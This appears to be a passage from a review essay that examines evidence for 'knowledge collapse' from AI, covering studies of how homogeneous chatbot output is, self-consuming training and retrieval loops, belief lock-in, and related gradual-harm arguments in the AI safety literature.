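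Headlines in late September and early October 2026 were gloomier than the paper by Wright and colleagues. The University of Copenhagen's press release of 26 September, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), also had "Researchers warn of 'knowledge collapse'" in its title. On the same day, the Danish newspaper B.T. published *Ensidig brug af chatbots kan resultere i videnskollaps* (2026) ("One-sided use of chatbots can result in knowledge collapse"). Cawley's *AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity* (2026), on the technology site TechRadar, also had "vicious cycle" in its title. Wright and colleagues warned of future risks, but they did not measure a cycle or find that human knowledge had narrowed.

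The University of Copenhagen also reported that GPT-5 gives at least 18.7% less varied information than Google, but search scored 18.7% higher than GPT-5, which puts GPT-5 about 15.7% below search. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026) repeated the error, but it reported both that chatbot answers had become more varied over three years and that they were still less varied than web search results.

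### Homogenization and the missing human baseline

Whether AI answers have become more varied depends partly on how researchers measure variety. When Wright and colleagues rescored the AI responses by the average similarity of whole texts, most of the increase in variety over time disappeared, along with the effects of RAG and model size. GPT-5's answers were still more varied than its predecessor's, and search results were still more varied than AI answers.

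That measure comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, a widely discussed study of homogenization by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They collected about 26,000 open-ended queries from real chatbot users and had more than 70 models each answer 100 of them, 50 times per query. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the lists on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same query was above 0.8.

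Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success. This is relevant to Peterson's simulation, which draws all AI samples from the same truncated curve. If competing systems give similar answers, a user gains little by consulting several.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argued in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this evidence was weaker than it looked. Jiang and colleagues had compared answers to the same query with answers to unrelated queries, which are bound to be less alike. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same query that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still had similarity scores above 0.8, compared with 61% of all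 same-query pairs in the original study, even with a setting meant to increase variety. Some convergence therefore remains, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question in the same style.

They also re-examined the study's best-known example, in which 25 models wrote metaphors about time and the answers appeared to form two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In the data they obtained from the original study, which covered 43 models, the river appeared in 90% of answers and weaving in about 3%. The remaining answers contained many rare metaphors. In a revised version of *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues describe two visually prominent regions and state that their comparison with unrelated queries is "not a matched baseline".

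Neither group has a usable human baseline, so it is hard to know whether AI answers are less varied than those of the people AI might replace. For example, people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that does so may be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but did not use them because they suspected that most came from AI. For factual topics, the search results in *What and Whose Knowledge?* partly substitute for a human baseline.

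### Which ideas disappear

In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) took their definition of knowledge collapse from Peterson and asked which ideas AI leaves out. They compared base models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions of the same models after post-training, the stage at which developers teach them to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. They asked the models for a solution to climate change in 64 wordings, used each wording 50 times, and sorted the replies into 48 topics.

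Post-training narrowed the range of solutions, and the range was narrower still in larger models. Renewable energy came up much more often, while social and political change and alternative economic systems came up less. Peter and colleagues described renewable energy as almost 50 times more likely to appear in the large post-trained models, but their figure is a ratio of odds. If a base model mentioned renewables in 20% of answers, multiplying the odds by 45 would raise this to about 92%, which is less than five times as often.

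The same pattern appeared in answers about poverty and homelessness, where universal basic income became more common and reform of landlordism became less common. This fits Peterson's suspicion that training on human preferences could favour simple answers, although post-training includes other steps and the experiment did not separate their effects. Many of the prompts also asked for the "best" or "most promising" solution in one sentence, which encourages a conventional answer. A model specialised in climate questions kept more of the original range, and general models told to brainstorm first did so to a lesser extent.

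These studies test how varied AI output is, which is one condition for knowledge collapse. Other works cite the idea as a premise, which shows that it has spread but adds no evidence for it. For example, *Doom Researching* (Adhikari, 2026) describes a habit of asking AI for one explanation after another without producing anything from the answers, and uses Peterson's argument to suggest that this habit could narrow the ideas of a whole research community. The paper is conceptual and contains no new data.

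Adhikari cites Alwin de Rooij and Michael Mose Biskjaer's meta-analysis of 19 studies, which found a small but statistically significant homogenization effect when people create things with AI. This evidence is closer to human behaviour than tests of AI output alone, but it concerns what people produce with AI, not what they know.

### What people share in public

The clearest sign of a change in human behaviour comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Kallel and El Louadi summarised a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. This fall was measured against comparable platforms and regions with restricted access to ChatGPT, which makes a general decline in online forums a less likely explanation. According to Kallel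 and El Louadi, activity later fell further, to levels last seen years earlier.

A drop in questions is mainly relevant to the economic model of Acemoglu and colleagues. It is weak evidence about the range of knowledge, which was Peterson's concern. If programmers now take routine questions to a chatbot and post only the unusual ones, the site could become smaller but more varied. To test his claim, researchers would need to measure how varied the remaining questions and answers are, as well as count them.

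Kallel and El Louadi also pointed out that programmers may now be working through the same problems in private chats or company wikis, where researchers cannot easily see them. Some of that knowledge would be lost to the public, but it would still exist. People may also spend the time they save on harder problems and publish what they learn. Kallel and El Louadi argued that systematic evidence of this would refute the central mechanism of the economic model. Workplace studies have found that AI makes people more productive, but have not shown whether they use the time saved to add to public knowledge.

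Wright and colleagues listed Wikipedia among the sources that knowledge collapse might affect, citing a 2025 paper by Christian Wagner and Ling Jiang on whether language models will diminish it. A fall in visits to Wikipedia would be ambiguous, because chatbots may pass on its facts to people who never open the site. A fall in the number of active editors would be better evidence for the economic model, and a narrowing of the subjects that people read and write about would be better evidence for Peterson's.

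## Feedback-loop experiments and the concern about gradual harm

In Peterson's simulation, knowledge collapses only when each generation starts from what the last one left behind. Measuring AI answers at a single moment can't test this, so several researchers have built loops that feed a language model's output back to it, either as training text or as documents it consults. Most of these experiments examine the effects on the models. One study also examines what people type into a chatbot over a year, and its question about fixed beliefs connects to the literature on AI safety.

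### One model or several

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, asked whether a group of models that learn from AI text would degrade less than a single model. They used about 0.8 million tokens (words or fragments of words) from Wikipedia and two small models, OPT-125m and GPT-2. In one condition, they trained a single model on all the text. In the others, they divided the same text at random into 2, 4 or 16 equal parts and trained a separate copy of the model on each part.

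After training, each copy read passages from its own part of the text and wrote continuations. Hodel and West pooled and shuffled the continuations, divided them equally among the copies and trained the copies again, for ten rounds in all. The total amount of text stayed the same, so each of 16 models trained on a sixteenth as much text as the single model did.

They scored the models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real Wikipedia text it has not trained on. The single model did best in the first round, when all the training text was real and it had the largest share, but it then deteriorated quickly. It still had the best average over the first three rounds (two for GPT-2), but a group of four did best over all ten. The group of 16 started badly but improved, and when Hodel and West extended the OPT-125m run to 20 rounds, the best number of models kept rising.

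Their explanation is that a model learns little from text it wrote itself, but a model that started from different passages may still learn something from it. Smaller shares also help in later rounds, because training on a smaller amount of bad text does less damage. In further tests, adding a second model trained on the same text did not prevent the decline, but pairing OPT-125m with GPT-2 worked better than pairing two models of the same kind. This suggests that the differences between models matter more than their number.

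When Hodel and West used models of about 350 million parameters, the best number of models over ten rounds rose from 4 to 16, the highest they tried. The larger single model started better than the small one but then declined more steeply. Replacing 10% of the AI text with original Wikipedia text in every round helped the single model most and reduced its disadvantage, but it barely changed the best number of models.

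Hodel and West estimate that commercial models have trillions of parameters and about a million times as much training text as the models in the experiment. The increase from 125 to 350 million parameters is tiny by comparison. The experiment shows that this kind of loop can damage a model and that variety can slow the damage, but it cannot show how many rounds a deployed system would withstand or how many different systems the world needs.

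The 16 models were also less varied than one might expect from their number. Hodel and West used Hill-Shannon diversity, which equals the number of models when all have equal shares, so it counts copies trained on random parts of the same text as distinct. Perplexity is also an average, so a model could keep a good score while losing rare facts.

Hodel and West cite Peterson but define knowledge collapse as degradation to a "narrow and inaccurate set of ideas", whereas knowledge in Peterson's model becomes narrow without becoming false. They also list him among researchers who expect model collapse to cause a collapse of knowledge, although his simulation involves no AI training.

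### Models that read their own articles

Peterson saw promise in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and Wright and colleagues found that it made answers more varied. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) tested what happens when a model retrieves documents it generated.

Druck and Smith used questions with no single right answer, such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?", and the web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited when answering them. A model answered each question ten times from those pages. It then expanded one or more of its answers into online articles, which became sources for the next round. For questions about named things, Druck and Smith called the answers collapsed when all ten listed the same ones. For other questions, they had GPT-5.2 compare the answers in pairs and called them collapsed when it judged every pair to be paraphrases.

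These are the results for questions about named things:

| How the model's articles became sources | Model | Questions | Collapsed at start | Collapsed at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They replaced every source in each round | GPT-5.2 Chat | 101 | 3% | 88% |
| They replaced one source per round | GPT-5.2 Chat | 101 | 3% | 88% |
| They joined a searchable pool | GPT-5.2 Chat | 101 | 2% | 77% |
| They joined a searchable pool | GPT-5.2 | 742 | 7% | 74% |

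Of the 1,528 runs, which covered 1,019 questions, 1,216 (79.6%) ended in collapse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro also collapsed on most questions. Runs without self-written articles did not collapse.

In the Twitch example, every streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none by the fifth round. One popular streamer, Ninja, disappeared, while another, xQc, went from half the answers to all of them. Names that appeared in few answers at the start were the most likely to drop out, which resembles the loss of tail knowledge. But names that began in every answer also dropped out 7–10% of the time, and nine runs of the Twitch question ended with different survivors. Peterson's simulation always preserves the middle of the curve, but in these runs chance helped determine which names made up the middle.

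After one of the model's articles replaced a source, 23% of the questions about named things had collapsed, compared with 29% when its articles replaced every source. After that single replacement, the model cited 39% of its own articles, 9% of other AI-written pages and 7% of human-written ones. Its own articles answered the questions more directly, but among sources with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, it still cited 38% of its own and 13% of the rest.

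Druck and Smith cite Peterson when they discuss human writers who draw on AI output. Suppose a journalist asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes her own article about the list. An AI detector would not flag the article, but its substance comes from the model, and the model may later retrieve it. Druck and Smith expect this to have a similar effect and call it a form of knowledge collapse. They add that writers already borrow from the same top Google results, and that AI makes the borrowing much easier.

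They did not test articles of this kind, and their experiments cannot show whether models favour their own articles for their content or their style. If style matters most, a human rewrite would have less influence.

The experiments did not show that RAG collapse is already happening. Only the model's own articles were added to the simulated web, so a question that began with ten sources ended with about 30 written by the model. On the real web, people keep publishing other pages, and AI companies may already filter out near-duplicates.

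### What changes when old data remain

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, objected to experiments that discard real data. They read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, some of which conflict. For example, when an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off, one group called the result collapse because the error had risen, while another disagreed because it had stopped rising.

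Hodel and West measured average error on real text, and Druck and Smith measured the similarity of answers. Peterson, however, is mainly concerned with the disappearance of the tails, which can happen while average error stays low.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues point out that nobody deletes the internet after training a model. New AI text joins the old human text. A simple case shows how much difference this makes. A program fits a line to noisy data, generates new data from the line, and fits again. If it keeps only the newest data, every round adds the same amount of expected squared error, and the total grows without limit. If it keeps everything, the newest batch is only 1/n of the data in round n, so that round adds only 1/n² as much error as the first:

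1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

The error therefore never rises more than 64% above its initial level. Hodel and West's experiment is closer to the first case, even with 10% original text. They also started each round of training from the previous round's weights, and Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues knew of no leading developer that did this.

Peterson's simulation also discards old data, because the public distribution depends on only the 100 most recent samples. In *RAG Collapse*, the original pages stayed in the searchable pool throughout, but the model read only the ten passages that the search ranked highest, and about three quarters of the questions still collapsed. Keeping old documents helps a system that trains on all of them more than it helps one that consults only a few.

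Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues also considered how long collapse would take. In a simple model of repeated sampling, the number of rounds before only one item remains grows with the amount of data. They concluded that developers could train trillions of models on internet-scale text before noticing the onset of total collapse.

Rare items can disappear much sooner because a single sample may miss them. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues note that research on accumulating data has dealt with average error and left the tails of the distribution largely unexamined. They do not cite Peterson, and their argument is about AI models, so it does not settle his claim about people.

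### When people and AI learn from each other

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, included people in the loop. They use "lock-in" for a state in which some beliefs become and remain dominant while the alternatives fade. Wright and colleagues list this work beside Peterson's among concerns about what societies know. Qiu and colleagues cite Peterson several times, including for the idea that falling diversity can serve as an early sign. In one place, they mistakenly list his paper among experiments on human subjects, although he did not study any.

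In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown number. Each person makes noisy observations and also consults the AI, which combines everyone's beliefs. The people treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier opinions. They therefore count the same evidence twice and become more confident. They report this confidence to the AI, which passes it back to them.

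If N is the number of participants including the AI, λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI, the group locks in to a false belief when

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and one AI, trust levels just above 0.1 are enough, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Above this threshold, each pass through the loop amplifies the group's confidence faster than new observations can correct it. Qiu and colleagues caution that a large population does not automatically meet the condition, because people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group.

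This failure differs from the narrowing in Peterson's model, because the group becomes certain of something wrong.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1-Nano and gave them opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority", also played by GPT-4.1-Nano, whose views came from the group. Opinions on all four topics converged near one end of the scale. The average opinion on the legacy of US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, for example, moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

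The simulated people received no new evidence about the world, and their instructions specified how much to trust the authority. The same small model played every role. The convergence may therefore partly reflect how readily that model agrees with its input.

For evidence from real users, the team analysed WildChat, a public collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and focused on the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Over time, these concepts became less varied among GPT-4 users but more varied among GPT-3.5 users.

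The researchers then looked at three dates on which the site switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, the trend in diversity turned downward each time. They also examined the most active 1% of users, controlling for language, time and other factors. All six diversity measures showed declines after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the main measure was just short of significance (p = 0.07).

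Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they do not know why the drops occurred. A new version may attract different tasks. People's messages also show what they want from a chatbot, which may differ from what they know or believe. Still, this evidence is closer to Peterson's subject than experiments in which models learn only from one another. Qiu and colleagues propose randomised trials to determine the cause, for example with a browser extension that alters chatbot answers for some users.

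Their argument also raises a problem for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Common training methods treat human feedback as a standard that the AI does not influence. If AI has already shaped the opinions of the people who give feedback, they may approve its mistakes, and their feedback becomes less effective at correcting it.

### Gradual harm in AI safety

Much of the literature on catastrophic AI risk is about sudden events, such as a powerful system seizing control. Two papers describe slower routes to catastrophe, and their arguments are similar in form to Peterson's.

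Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposed an "accumulative" hypothesis that many smaller disruptions caused by AI could gradually weaken institutions, markets and trust until a modest shock causes a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover. She posted the first version of her paper in January 2024, about three months before Peterson's appeared, so her hypothesis did not originate with his.

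Knowledge collapse could be one of the disruptions she has in mind, since a society with fewer ideas to draw on might cope less well with a shock. That connection is an inference, because her survey of social risks covers manipulation, misinformation, surveillance and several others, but not the narrowing of accurate knowledge. Peterson's simulation also contains no shock and no final breakdown. The economic model of Acemoglu and colleagues is closer to her account, because in it a community whose general knowledge falls below a threshold can lose all of it.

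In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system plotting against them. The economy, culture and the state serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, for example, and companies need workers and customers. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions have less reason to look after people. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder to keep it in the others.

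The chapter on culture comes closest to Peterson's argument. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to rely increasingly on AI to select and interpret what they read, while AI-generated work enters the training data of later systems. But they do not cite Peterson, and variety is not their main concern. In one of their scenarios, human culture flourishes more than ever but has little effect on the direction of society. In another, AI speeds up the spread of extreme ideologies, which is nearly the opposite of the drift towards the middle that Peterson describes.

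People's loss of influence and the narrowing of knowledge could therefore each happen without the other, but they could also reinforce each other. Citizens who know of fewer alternatives may find it harder to notice that an institution has stopped serving them, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that disempowerment could undermine society's usual ways of correcting course. But neither they nor Peterson makes the full argument that the two processes could reinforce each other.

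*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques both gradual scenarios and identifies their shared assumption that AI will continue to progress without interruption. Peterson does not need this assumption because the AI in his simulation never becomes more capable.

A third document, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), involved people linked to this debate. It reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writing group included Kasirzadeh, as well as Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, two of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Daron Acemoglu was a senior adviser. The contents page and the list of key developments do not mention knowledge collapse. The nearest heading, "Risks to human autonomy", is on a related subject but is not evidence that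 Peterson influenced the report.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* is the only one of these works on slow or self-reinforcing social harm with a clear citation link to Peterson. The others also describe damage that builds up from ordinary choices, but the possible outcomes they describe are much worse, up to human extinction.

Peterson did not claim that AI would take power, deceive its users or pursue goals of its own, and he did not think his results justified a ban.
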